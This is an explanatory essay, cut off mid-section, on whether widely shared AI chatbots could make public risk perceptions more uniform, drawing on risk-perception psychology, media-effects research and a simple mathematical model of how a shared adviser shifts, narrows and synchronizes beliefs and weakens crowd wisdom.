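# Could shared language models make public perceptions of risk more alike?

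## What risk perception is and what it would mean for it to become uniform

Risk perception is a person's judgment of how likely and how serious a hazard is, including how frightening it feels. People have usually formed that judgment from experience, other people and the news. Many now also ask an AI chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude whether a new virus is likely to spread, or how bad climate change will get. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and Google Research, states that millions of people worldwide use such systems as guides to the world around them. If three or four chatbots handled most of these questions and all overstated the same danger, millions of people could pick up the same mistake, possibly within the same few weeks.

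Perceiving a risk, which is the concern here, is different from being willing to take it. Two climbers can agree that a route kills one climber in a thousand, even if only one of them is willing to climb it. Psychologists call that willingness a risk attitude. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) applies the same distinction to AI systems, since a system can make the same choice because it misjudges a risk or because it likes risk.

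### How psychologists measure it

The study of risk perception grew out of a disagreement in the 1960s and 1970s, when many engineers thought nuclear power was safe, much of the public did not, and officials wanted to know why. The engineer Chauncey Starr proposed inferring acceptable risk from economic data, on the theory that people's behavior reveals the dangers they will tolerate. Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues instead asked people directly. In *How safe is safe enough?* (1978), 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organization, numerically rated the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. They generally thought current risks were too high, and their risk ratings had little systematic relation to their benefit ratings.

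The psychometric paradigm is a method of collecting numerical ratings of many hazards and looking for the structure underlying them. Paul Slovic, Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein used it in *Rating the Risks* to compare experts with three groups of lay people. Participants ordered 30 hazards from least to most risky, gave the least risky one a score of 10, and scored the rest in proportion, so they gave a 200 to a hazard they judged twenty times as risky. Members of the League of Women Voters and students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest. The third lay group, members of the Active Club, ranked it eighth, and the experts rated it much lower than the lay groups did.

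For the 25 hazards with usable death statistics, the experts' scores closely followed the annual number of deaths, while the lay scores followed it only moderately. Part of the gap came from how many deaths people imagined in a disastrous year. Almost 40 percent of respondents expected nuclear power to cause more than 10,000 deaths if the next year was disastrous, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000. The official Reactor Safety Study of the time estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths and had about a 1 in 2 million chance of happening in the coming year.

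How the hazards felt explained the rest. All the groups also rated each hazard on nine qualities, such as whether people face it voluntarily and whether it kills one person at a time or many at once. These ratings tended to be correlated, and factor analysis, a statistical method for summarizing correlated ratings with fewer dimensions, reduced them to two, usually called "dread" and "unknown". Nuclear power scored high on both. People saw it as catastrophic, fatal and beyond their control, and also as unfamiliar, with delayed harm. X-rays involve radiation too, but people found them more familiar and less dreadful, and rated them less risky.

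The experts described the hazards much as everyone else did, but their risk scores had no relation to any of the nine qualities. By contrast, dread, lethality and people's own estimates of deaths predicted the League members' and students' scores almost perfectly. So people can agree on what a hazard is like and still disagree on how risky it is. Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) concluded from this kind of work that well-meant safety policy can fail if regulators do not understand how the public thinks about danger.

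### What text contains about fear

Thirty hazards are too few to test whether written language reflects these judgments. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, built the Basel Risk Norms, which cover 1,004 sources of risk, including vaccination, nuclear energy and artificial intelligence. In one sample of 1,506 people, each person rated how risky or safe 100 of these sources were, on a scale from –100 to 100. A second sample of 2,360 people rated the sources on the nine psychometric qualities.

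The larger set complicates the two-dimensional picture. Two dimensions still accounted for almost 80 percent of the variation in the nine ratings, but nearly all of that came from the first, and the second added only slightly more than the third. The first dimension was recognizably dread, but the second matched "unknown" poorly.

The researchers then tried to predict the average risk rating of each hazard from text alone. They used word embeddings, which represent each word as a long list of numbers computed from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. They fitted a statistical model on some of the hazards and tested it on others they had held back. Word2Vec, an early embedding trained on about 100 billion words of news, explained 72 percent of the variance in average ratings. GloVe also explained 72 percent, and BERT explained 68 percent. The nine psychometric ratings, which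 come from asking people directly about each hazard, explained 82 percent.

The program got a lot of information about public fear from word use, which makes it plausible that any system trained on text picks up some version of the same fears. This falls well short of showing that a chatbot passes them on. The researchers needed human ratings to fit a model that could extract the information from the text. They also predicted averages among English speakers, which don't show how much young and old people, or two political camps, differ over the same hazard.

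The Norms also provide a baseline from a time when almost nobody consulted chatbots. Hussain and colleagues finished collecting the ratings on October 10, 2022, just before the public launch of ChatGPT. About 150 people rated each hazard, so a repeat of the survey could measure changes in the spread of opinion as well as the average. A change would not by itself prove that chatbots caused it, since much else has happened since 2022.

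### What language models add

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text, and a chatbot is a language model set up for conversation. The model first learns to predict text, and in doing so it stores a great deal of information about the world. In the next stage, called post-training, developers use human or automated feedback to reward answers rated helpful and safe, and answers that score badly become rare.

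Pretraining and post-training could both make models' answers more alike. Developers pretrain models on overlapping collections of text, and post-training then removes much of that text's variety. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, argue that current post-training favors responses that seem uncontroversial, and so narrows the range of ideas a model will express. *When artificial intelligence makes everything similar* (2026) describes the same tendency as statistical "regression toward the mean", in which generative AI's output varies less than the real-world material it stands in for.

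There is some evidence that models do not settle on the public's average view of risk, which makes a loss of variety more worrying. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models given risk questionnaires designed for people showed far more concern than people do about risks to health and morality. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, which included GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and a questionnaire score is quite different from what a worried user reads in a conversation. Still, the result is a reason to check each hazard separately rather than assume that chatbots repeat public opinion.

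### Shift, narrowing and synchrony

"Beliefs become more uniform" can mean several things, and evidence for one is easy to report as evidence for another. Suppose five neighbors put the chance of a serious flood in their town over the next ten years at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 percent.

| What happens | Beliefs afterwards (%) | Average | Gap between highest and lowest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 30 | 40 |
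| Everyone goes up by 10 points | 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Everyone moves halfway toward 30 | 20, 25, 30, 35, 40 | 30 | 20 |
| Everyone moves halfway toward 50 | 30, 35, 40, 45, 50 | 40 | 20 |

A *shift* is a change in the average belief. In the second row, the neighbors are more worried but disagree as much as before. *Narrowing* is a fall in the spread of beliefs. In the third row, the spread falls but the average stays the same, so a survey that reported only the average would find no change. The last row shows both, which is what would happen if all five neighbors consulted a chatbot that answered "50 percent" and each moved their own estimate halfway toward that number.

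*Synchrony* concerns timing, so a single row cannot show it, and detecting it takes repeated measurements of the same population. Suppose the neighbors in one town raise their estimates by 10 points one by one over a year, each for a private reason, such as seeing the river rise or reading an insurance letter. In a second town, they all do so in the same week of March, because a developer updated the chatbot they use. By December the two towns look identical, but the second town's estimates moved together suddenly, and another update could reverse them just as suddenly. That difference matters a good deal to a water authority or anyone selling flood insurance.

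*Homogenization* is the usual umbrella word. It most naturally means narrowing, but writers use it for all three.

### Agreement and error

None of these changes is bad in itself. If the true chance of a flood is 50 percent, the chatbot in the last row of the table has helped the neighbors. Some of the respondents in *Rating the Risks* expected a nuclear disaster to cause thirty times as many deaths as was credible according to the Reactor Safety Study. If the study was right, a source that persuaded everyone of the study's figure would have made opinions more alike by making them more accurate. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues grant that some standardization is useful, because people need to understand one another. They object to agreement that comes from the models' shared leanings when people think it comes from shared evidence. A survey of beliefs cannot distinguish these two kinds of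 agreement, so somebody also has to check whether the answers are correct.

Advice can improve each person's judgment and still make the group's judgment worse. If 101 people decide independently whether their tap water is safe, and each is right 70 percent of the time, their mistakes mostly cancel and the majority is right more than 99.99 percent of the time. If they all instead believe the same chatbot, which is right 90 percent of the time, each person is right more often, but the majority is now wrong 10 percent of the time because everyone makes the same mistakes.

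This is the reasoning of Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about voting. Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) use the theorem in *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies*, an earlier draft of the same argument, to explain why correlated errors matter. They also concede that real people were never independent, because they read the same newspapers and react to the same events. The tap-water case therefore exaggerates the loss, which depends on how much correlation chatbots add to what was already there.

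For some parts of risk perception, it is not clear what would count as an error. Annual deaths have a true value, but it is partly a question of values how much more a society should dread one accident that kills a thousand people than a thousand accidents that kill one each. If chatbots taught everyone to rank hazards by deaths alone, as the experts in *Rating the Risks* did, public opinion would become more uniform and closer to the statistics, but some people would reasonably object that it no longer accounted for something that matters.

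### Who has raised the concern

Both AI developers and their critics have raised versions of this worry. Marchal and colleagues call it "epistemic homogenization", meaning that whole societies may come to frame problems and weigh evidence in the same few ways if most people rely on systems with overlapping training data and similar objectives. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, lists "homogenization of views" among the outcomes its model should avoid. The reason given in *Claude's Constitution* (2026) is that Claude talks with so many people at once that its way of answering a question works more like a policy than like one person's choice. This is also the reason to take synchrony in risk perception seriously, because a policy can change for everybody on the same day.

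Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, use the label "belief homogenization" for a narrower claim than it suggests. They expect AI to shrink the range of available framings, not to convert everyone to one ideology. They think this will be hard to notice because conversations with AI are private. By contrast, when a newspaper prints something false, its rivals can point it out in public.

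The psychologists Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) warn in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* that language models may also standardize how people write and reason. According to Grimmett's *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, an account from their university, they fear a loss of collective wisdom and adaptability. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) calls the problem "manufactured consensus" but notes that models differ on particular issues, even within the same family.

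Most of this literature is about writing, reasoning or politics rather than hazards. However, Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, warns that AI systems may convey a consensus about the dangers of AI that humans do not share.

### The links in the hypothesis

For shared chatbots to give the public a shared misperception of some hazard, five things have to be true together.

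1. The models give similar answers about the hazard. If their errors point in different directions, people who use different chatbots pick up different mistakes.
2. The answers are biased, meaning that they depart from the best available evidence in a consistent direction.
3. Many people ask. The share of a population that consults chatbots about a hazard is the *reach*, and heavy use of chatbots for homework or programming does not count toward it.
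4. Users move toward the answer. *Uptake* is how far they go, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way).
5. Nothing cancels the effect. A chatbot that tells anxious users they are right to be anxious and calm users that they are right to be calm would keep them apart, and friends, doctors or news reports might pull people back afterwards.

Not every outcome requires every link. Narrowing can happen even when the models' answers are perfectly accurate, so it does not depend on the second link. Synchrony requires the answers to change at about the same time, so similar answers that never change would not produce it. A shift in the average requires that the models' errors do not cancel out across their users, but the models need not agree closely.

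The links also differ in how easy they are to study. Anyone with access to the models can measure the first link in an afternoon by asking them all the same question. Measuring the fourth requires an experiment with human participants, and measuring the fifth requires following people in their ordinary lives for months. No study has yet measured the whole chain in the general public.

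## How newspapers and television have shaped shared fears

Newspapers and television gave millions of people the same stories about danger long before chatbots existed. Researchers have spent more than fifty years studying whether this made people fear the same things. They have found strong evidence that coverage of danger is skewed, but much weaker evidence that people's beliefs are skewed in the same way.

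### What the news puts on the agenda

Agenda-setting is the idea that the news affects which issues people consider important, even when it does not change their opinions about them. The proposed explanation is that people can follow only a few problems at once, and they treat prominent, repeated coverage as a sign that a problem matters. In the classic study, Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw interviewed 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign. They compared the issues the voters named as most important with the issues covered most in the news those voters used, and found that the two rankings were nearly identical.

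A match like that doesn't show that news coverage shapes public fears, because editors may cover what readers already worry about, and both may be reacting to the same events. The same problem arises with health hazards. In *Comparing frequency of online news coverage worldwide mortality and perceived risk*, the amount of coverage a disease or injury got in major online outlets correlated with how risky the public thought it was, but also with how many people it killed worldwide. Participants also rated every cause of death as less of a risk to themselves than to society. A common source might therefore lead people to agree on how dangerous a disease is in general without making them equally afraid of catching it.

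### Causes of death in the news and in people's estimates

In 1979 Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic compared how often newspapers reported various causes of death with how many people died of them. *Charting Death*, an online analysis of news coverage, quotes their finding that diseases killed almost 1,000 times as many people as homicides did, but newspapers ran about three times as many articles about homicides as about diseases. The homicide articles also tended to be more than twice as long as articles about deaths from diseases and accidents.

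In a companion paper, *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked people to estimate how many Americans died each year from each of 41 causes. They concluded that people overestimate deaths from dramatic causes, such as tornadoes and homicide, and underestimate deaths from less dramatic ones, such as diabetes and stroke. The newspaper they analyzed had a similar bias. It reported homicides 9.6 times as often as suicides, although suicides were more common, and regression analyses suggested a link between coverage and people's estimates. The usual explanation is the availability heuristic, in which people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Someone who has read about ten murders this month and no deaths from diabetes will recall murders much more easily.

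Textbooks have repeated this result for decades, but the original researchers never tested statistically whether people misjudged dramatic and undramatic causes of death differently. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, ran this test and looked for replications. Of the 816 articles the search found, only two had measured both coverage and people's estimates for most of the same causes, one from Germany and one from Switzerland. Pachur ranked the causes in each country by actual deaths, coverage and estimated deaths, and looked at where the rankings differed.

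The media overrepresented dramatic causes of death in all three datasets, but people reliably overestimated them only in the original American one. When Pachur combined the datasets, the evidence favored no difference in how people misjudged dramatic and undramatic causes. Further analyses suggested that people estimate how common a cause of death is from cases in their own social circles rather than in the media.

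I would be wrong to call the old claim dead on this evidence.

The three datasets cover only 204 people, and rankings miss some errors. If everyone doubled their estimate of homicides without changing where homicide ranked among causes of death, Pachur's method would detect no change. Estimated frequency is also only part of risk perception, so the news could make people more afraid of murder without making them think it is more common. Still, the best-known example of the media distorting beliefs about risk has thin support.

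News coverage of causes of death is still out of proportion to the number of people they kill. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compares deaths from 15 causes in the United States in 2023 with coverage in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Fox News website. Heart disease and cancer caused 56 percent of these deaths but got 7 percent of the coverage. Homicide and terrorism got more than half, although terrorism killed only 16 people in the country that year. The three outlets have different politics but divided their coverage among the causes in much the same way.

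News coverage is therefore similar across sources, has a consistent bias and reaches a very large audience. These are the first three links in the chatbot hypothesis. Pachur's results suggest that uptake can still be weak.

### Television and the mean world

Our World in Data also cites a 2024 survey in which 33 percent of Americans who often got local crime news were extremely concerned about crime affecting them or their family, compared with 10 percent of those who rarely got it. The news may have frightened them, but people who live near more crime also have more reason to follow crime news and to worry.

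Researchers studying television have argued over the same problem for decades. In the 1970s, George Gerbner and colleagues recorded years of American programs and found that violence was their most common ingredient. They proposed that heavy viewers gradually come to see the real world as similar to the one on the screen, a process they called cultivation. Callanan and Rosenberger (2017) explain in *Cultivation Theory* that Gerbner focused on long, repeated exposure to patterns common to most programs, not the effect of any single show. Heavy viewers were more afraid of crime and overestimated how common it was. Gerbner's group also suggested that heavy viewers trusted other people less, and called this outlook the "mean-world view".

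Mainstreaming is the finding that heavy television viewers from different groups hold more similar views than light viewers do. For example, suppose 70 percent of light viewers in cities and 30 percent of light viewers in the countryside are afraid to walk alone at night, while among heavy viewers the figure is 50 percent in both places. If all four groups are the same size, a researcher who compared only the totals would find no effect of television, because half of the light viewers and half of the heavy viewers are afraid.

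A 2021 meta-analysis of cultivation research since the 1970s pooled 3,842 effect sizes from 406 separate samples and found an overall effect of 0.107. Read as a correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, this is small. Viewing would account for about 1 percent of the variation in beliefs. If researchers split people into heavier-viewing and lighter-viewing halves, about 53 in 100 of the heavier viewers would hold the television-like belief more strongly than the typical person, compared with 47 in 100 of the lighter viewers. (This assumes that both viewing and beliefs follow a bell curve.) A difference that size could matter to an election or a public health campaign, but it would be almost no help in predicting what a particular viewer believes.

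The effect has stayed stable over the decades, even though television has changed a great deal. However, smaller samples gave larger effects, which often happens when small studies with weak results go unpublished, so the true effect may be smaller. The figure also measures how beliefs differ between people who watch more and less television, which is closer to evidence that television shifts beliefs than that it makes them more alike.

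None of this establishes that television caused the beliefs. The sociologist Michael Hughes objected in 1980 that a third variable could explain the relationship. People in dangerous neighborhoods might stay home in the evening, watch more television and be afraid for good reason. Fear could also lead people to watch more television, if fearful people prefer to stay in.

Gerbner's group replied that even when statistical controls make the overall correlation disappear, mainstreaming may still be occurring, with television pulling different groups in opposite directions, as in the example of the city and the countryside. They also argued that comparing heavy with light viewers understates television's influence, because light viewers still watch some television and live among people who watch more.

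The reply explains how a real effect could be hard to see, but it doesn't rule out a third variable within each group. It is also difficult to refute, because Gerbner's group proposed resonance alongside mainstreaming. In resonance, television has more effect on people whose own lives resemble what they see. If heavy viewers in different groups are more alike, that counts as mainstreaming, and if they are further apart, it can count as resonance.

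### How a hazard's reputation grows or shrinks

News of a hazard usually passes through several people or organizations before it reaches someone, whereas cultivation theory treats television as a single source that acts on each viewer. In *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988), Kasperson, Renn and colleagues set out to explain why hazards that experts consider minor sometimes cause enormous public reactions. They described a chain of "amplification stations", which include scientists, government agencies, journalists, activist groups and friends. Each station filters and interprets the information it receives, then passes on a changed version that can raise or lower concern.

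The changes can start before any journalist is involved. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) assessed the risks of ethylene dibromide, a chemical that farmers used to fumigate soil and grain. The public was already worried about contaminated food and groundwater, so the agency focused on those, although it knew that leaded gasoline also exposed many people to the chemical through the air. Politicians, reporters and the public then heard about the cancer risks from food and water but not about those from the air.

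Kasperson and colleagues identify four features of information that affect how far concern grows: its volume, how much people dispute it, how dramatic it is, and what it symbolizes. Heavy coverage can raise concern even when it is accurate. Disputes between experts can also raise concern, because they suggest that nobody understands the hazard.

Public reactions then have further effects, which the researchers compare to ripples from a stone dropped into a pond. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant was unlikely to kill anyone through radiation, but it led to stricter regulation, more opposition to nuclear power and reduced operation of reactors around the world. When Switzerland recalled 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese, rival French producers were pleased at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese then fell by more than 25 percent, regardless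 of who made it.

The same process can also reduce concern. Kasperson and colleagues give indoor radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt as examples of serious hazards that attracted little public interest. They expected conversations among friends and co-workers to make perceptions diverge, because each group interprets a hazard according to its own values. People who get their information from the same source may therefore still form different beliefs about a risk.

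Kasperson and colleagues called their account a "fledgling conceptual framework" and did not claim it could predict which hazards would alarm the public. Experiments can test parts of it. Jagiello and Hills (2018) describe an experiment by Moussaïd and colleagues in which people passed a message about a controversial topic along a chain, and it came to convey more risk as it was passed on.

Kim and Jung (2025), in *How Generative AI Went From Innovation to Risk*, applied the framework to generative AI in South Korea. They collected 56,468 news articles published between January 2023 and June 2024 on Naver, the country's largest portal, along with 68,393 of the most popular reader comments. They used a program to group the text into topics, then scored how closely the topics resembled descriptions of 22 known risks of generative AI, with 1 as the closest possible match.

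The articles were mostly about business, including semiconductors, robots and the stock market. Prominent topics in the comments included short selling, smartphones, game regulation and losses on cryptocurrency. Among the 22 risks, cybersecurity matched the articles best, with a score of 0.576, while misuse matched the comments best, at 0.507. Job losses were among the five best matches for the comments but not for the articles. Kim and Jung conclude that the media amplified some risks but had limited influence on what the public discussed.

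That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is fairly weak. Three of the top five risks were the same in both lists. Kim and Jung treat only scores of at least 0.5 as meaningful, and just two risks reached that level in the comments. People who comment on news sites also aren't typical of the public, and a comment about jobs doesn't show how worried the commenter is. At most, the study shows that readers of the same articles don't simply repeat what those articles emphasize.

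### When fear spreads from person to person

Sometimes concern about a risk does spread widely. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) explains this by combining the availability heuristic with two kinds of social influence. The first is learning from others. Suppose parents decide one after another whether to stop buying apples, and each can see what earlier parents did. The first two have read alarming articles, and they stop. The third has read a reassuring one, but two decisions seem to outweigh one article, so the third stops too. The fourth sees three parents avoiding apples and can't tell that one of them had doubts.

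The other influence is reputation, since people who privately doubt the danger may keep quiet so as not to seem callous. As doubters fall silent, alarming examples make up more of what everyone hears, which makes the danger easier to imagine and more believable. Kuran and Sunstein call this self-reinforcing process an availability cascade, and they call the activists, companies or officials who try to start one "availability entrepreneurs".

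In 1989 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, estimated that about one in 4,200 preschool children exposed to Alar, a chemical sprayed on apples, would develop cancer by age six. It based the estimate on preliminary tests in rodents. The group planned for people to hear the message repeatedly from many outlets, and the television program *60 Minutes* presented the story in front of an apple marked with a skull and crossbones. Demand for apples collapsed. One caller asked whether to pour apple juice down the drain or take it to a toxic waste dump. The Environmental Protection Agency estimated the risk at one in 111,000, and later at one in 250,000, but schools and shops had removed apples by the time it announced its first figure. Growers in Washington State lost at least $125 million in six months.

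After TWA Flight 800 crashed in 1996 and killed 230 people, there were signs that officials did not believe terrorists were responsible. Rejecting the theory seemed heartless, so they took it seriously in public, and the government adopted costly new security measures.

Kuran and Sunstein chose these case studies because they fit their argument, and they acknowledge that some scientists defended the evidence against Alar. Cascades also don't always make a whole country more alike. They can stay within one town or political group, and *Precautions against What?* (Sunstein, 2005) uses them to help explain why groups and nations fear different things. *Fear of Democracy* (Kahan, Slovic and colleagues, 2006) criticizes Sunstein's approach to risk for giving too little weight to cultural worldviews. On its account, arguments about risk regulation are partly about whose vision of society the law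 should endorse, which a shared source of facts would not settle.

### What carries over to chatbots

A newspaper can alarm readers about a chemical they had never heard of. Chatbot users usually choose the subject themselves, so a chatbot has less influence over which risks they consider, except when someone asks an open question such as what to worry about before moving to Florida. The news can still determine when people ask. If a report of an outbreak sends millions of people to the same few chatbots on the same morning, much of what they learn about it will come from the same models. Their perceptions of risk could plausibly shift at the same time, even if the models' answers never change.

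Chatbots also give a different kind of information from the news, which mostly reports individual cases and leaves readers to work out how common they are. A chatbot can state that a cause of death kills one person in 10,000 each year. Pachur's finding that people rely on their own social circles therefore has unclear implications for chatbots. Users may discount a chatbot as they seem to discount the news, or they may treat it more like a well-informed friend, and research on television can't show which is right.

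Chatbots can also respond to objections. Kasperson and colleagues doubted that reassuring coverage can undo frightening coverage, and quoted the physicist Alvin Weinberg's remark that it is much harder to "unscare" people than to scare them. But a chatbot, unlike a television program, can answer someone who says her uncle got sick after eating the food in question. That might make it better at calming people, or better at frightening them if it is wrong.

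The comparison with cascades is the weakest, because conversations with chatbots are private. Kuran and Sunstein specify that there is no cascade when millions of people detect the same danger at the same time but independently, since nobody is reacting to anybody else. Millions of people getting the same alarming answer in private would fit that description, because they would face no pressure to conform and see no crowd to follow. A cascade could still begin if people acted on the answer publicly, or if they repeated it to others and so made the chatbot another amplification station.

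Everyone who watched the *60 Minutes* report on Alar saw the same images of an apple and a skull, but two people who ask a chatbot about pesticides may get different answers, so researchers can't assume a common message as Gerbner could with television. Unlike Gerbner, who began when almost everyone in America already watched television, they can still randomly assign some people to consult a chatbot and others not to. They can also record every answer each person receives.

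## How a shared adviser changes the spread of beliefs: a simple model

We need some arithmetic to get from single conversations to public opinion, because even a complete record of chatbot answers would not show what happens across a whole population. A model with five numbers covers most of that arithmetic. The numbers in the examples below are invented unless a source is cited.

### From one user to a town

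Suppose a resident puts the chance of a serious flood at b percent, and a chatbot answers m percent. Uptake, w, is the share of the gap that the resident closes, so the new belief is

(1 − w)b + wm

A resident who starts at 50, hears 10 and has an uptake of 0.3 ends at 38.

Now take the whole town. Beliefs start with an average of μ and a standard deviation of σ, which measures how far people typically are from the average. A share p of residents, the reach, asks the chatbot. Assume for now that the askers are a random sample, that they all get the same answer and that they all have the same uptake. Their average moves from μ to μ − w(μ − m). Everyone else stays put, so the town's average becomes

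μ − pw(μ − m)

The shift in the average belief depends only on the product of reach and uptake. If 40 percent of people close 30 percent of the gap between their own belief and the adviser's answer, the average shifts as much as it would if 12 percent of people adopted the answer outright.

The spread takes one more step. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, and the variance of a mixed population is the average variance inside its groups plus a term for the distance between the groups' averages. Among non-askers the variance is still σ². Askers have all moved the same fraction of the way to the same point, so their variance is (1 − w)²σ². The two groups' averages are now w(μ − m) apart, which adds the last term:

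(1 − p)σ² + p(1 − w)²σ² + p(1 − p)w²(μ − m)²

Suppose the town starts with an average of 30 and a standard deviation of 25, and the chatbot answers 10. With an uptake of 0.3 and a reach of 0.4, the askers end up with an average of 24 and a standard deviation of 17.5. The whole town's average falls to 27.6 and its standard deviation to about 22.5.

Those changes are modest, given that four in ten people consult the chatbot and its risk estimate is a third of what they believed. They would also be hard to detect, because two surveys the size of the Basel Risk Norms, with about 150 ratings per hazard, would often differ by 2.4 points through sampling error alone.

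### When the spread grows

A shared adviser can also make people's beliefs differ more. Suppose residents nearly agree, with an average of 30 and a standard deviation of 5, the chatbot answers 90, and uptake is 0.5.

| Reach | Average belief | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 30 | 5 |
| 10% | 33 | 10.2 |
| 50% | 45 | 15.5 |
| 90% | 57 | 9.4 |
| 100% | 60 | 2.5 |

At a reach of 50 percent, the spread has tripled because askers average 60 and non-askers average 30. A pollster surveying the town at that point might conclude that chatbots polarize people. If the other half later started asking too, the town's beliefs would end up more uniform than they were at the start.

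The spread grows only if (μ − m)² is larger than σ²(2 − w)/[w(1 − p)]. In the flood example with the wide starting spread, the chatbot's answer would have to be about 77 points from the average, which is impossible on a scale from 0 to 100 when the average is 30. So the spread grows only for hazards on which people mostly agree with one another and the chatbot's answer is far from their estimates.

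### What sharing adds

Beliefs can also narrow when residents get different advice. Suppose everyone in the first town asks, but each resident hears a different number, and these numbers vary as widely as the residents' own beliefs and are unrelated to them. The formula then gains a term, pw²v, where v is the variance of the answers. With an uptake of 0.3, the standard deviation falls from 25 to 19.0, compared with 17.5 if everyone hears the same number. Most of the narrowing therefore comes from taking any advice, because advice tends to draw people away from extreme views even when they don't all hear the same number. A fall in the spread of public beliefs would therefore be poor evidence that chatbots agree with one another.

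Sharing an adviser matters much more for the average belief. A single adviser's mistake shifts the average by pw times the mistake, whereas unrelated mistakes by many advisers would mostly cancel out.

A shared chatbot can also make people's beliefs change together. If an update changes its answer by Δ, then once users have asked again, the average belief differs by pwΔ from what it would otherwise have been. With a reach p of 0.4 and an uptake w of 0.3, an update from 10 to 20 moves the average by 1.2 points, whether in a village of 1,000 or a country of 100 million. If people instead changed their minds for private reasons, each moving up or down at random by about 10 points, the average would typically move by 0.3 points in the village and 0.001 in the country.

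### Why crowds need different mistakes

The "wisdom of crowds" is the finding that the average or median of many guesses is often more accurate than most of the guesses. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* describes the classic case, in which Francis Galton collected hundreds of guesses at the weight of an ox at a farmers' fair and found that the median was more accurate than individual guesses.

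It works to the extent that people make different mistakes. Suppose n people answer a series of questions, their errors have a standard deviation of s, and the errors of any two people have a correlation of ρ, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The variance of the crowd's average error is then

s²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

If s is 20 and the crowd has 1,000 people, the standard deviation of the crowd's error is 0.6 when individual errors are independent and 6.4 when their correlation is 0.1. With a million people and the same correlation, it would still be 6.3, because a larger crowd shrinks (1 − ρ)/n but does not change ρ.

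Another way to express the loss is the effective number of independent sources, which is how many independent people would do as well as this crowd:

n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For the 1,000 people whose errors correlate at 0.1, the effective number is 9.9. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points out that the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, so no crowd with a correlation of 0.1 is more informative than ten independent people. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) had already shown the general result that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

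A correlation of 0.1 is at the low end of the range that Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gives as typical for human forecasters, which is 0.1 to 0.3. At 0.3, the ceiling is 3.3 people. The ceiling is lower still for repeated answers from one model. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, found that 30 answers from the same model were worth about 1.1 independent ones. On any one question, the answers varied independently around the same wrong value, so averaging removed the variation but not the shared error.

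Agreement among people who have all consulted one source can therefore look like much stronger evidence than it is. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments*, use log-odds to compare the weight of an AI system's verdict with that of people's private impressions. By that measure, the chatbot's verdict in the earlier tap-water example is worth 2.6 people's own impressions, so 101 people who agreed only because they believed the chatbot would provide about as much evidence as two or three who had made up their own minds. Onlookers may well miss this. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, cite experiments in which individuals and small groups often treated correlated signals as independent.

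### What the adviser does to the crowd

The belief model and the crowd formula fit together. Suppose all 1,000 people consult one chatbot with an uptake of 0.3, so that each person's error becomes 0.7 of their own plus 0.3 of the chatbot's. Before asking, individuals typically miss by 20 points. ("Typically" here means the square root of the average squared error.)

| Errors before anyone asks | Chatbot's typical error | Individual error afterwards | Crowd error before | Crowd error afterwards |
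| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 20, unrelated to people's | 15.2 | 0.6 | 6.0 |
| Correlated at 0.1 | 20, unrelated to people's | 15.2 | 6.4 | 7.5 |
| Correlated at 0.1 | 10, unrelated to people's | 14.3 | 6.4 | 5.4 |
| Correlated at 0.1 | 10, in line with the error people share | 15.2 | 6.4 | 7.4 |

Individuals become more accurate in every row, even when the chatbot is no more accurate than they are. The crowd's average becomes ten times worse in the first row, where people's errors start out fully independent. When their errors start out correlated to a realistic degree, the damage is much smaller, and a fairly accurate chatbot whose errors are unrelated to theirs improves the crowd's average, even though the chatbot alone is less accurate than that average. An equally accurate chatbot makes the average worse if it errs in the direction people already lean, which is plausible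 for a system trained on what people write.

This agrees with a more general analysis, *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues, 2014), which found that the best judge to add to a crowd is the one who differs most from the others, sometimes even when that judge is somewhat less skilled. It also found that a biased crowd is usually still more accurate than one of its members. In all four rows, the crowd's average remains far more accurate than the typical individual.

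### The experiment in Zurich

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested what happens when people learn what others think. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006. The students sat in separate cubicles, answered each question five times and earned money for accurate answers. After each round, they saw the group's average guess for two of the questions, everyone's guesses for another two, and nothing about the others' guesses for the remaining two.

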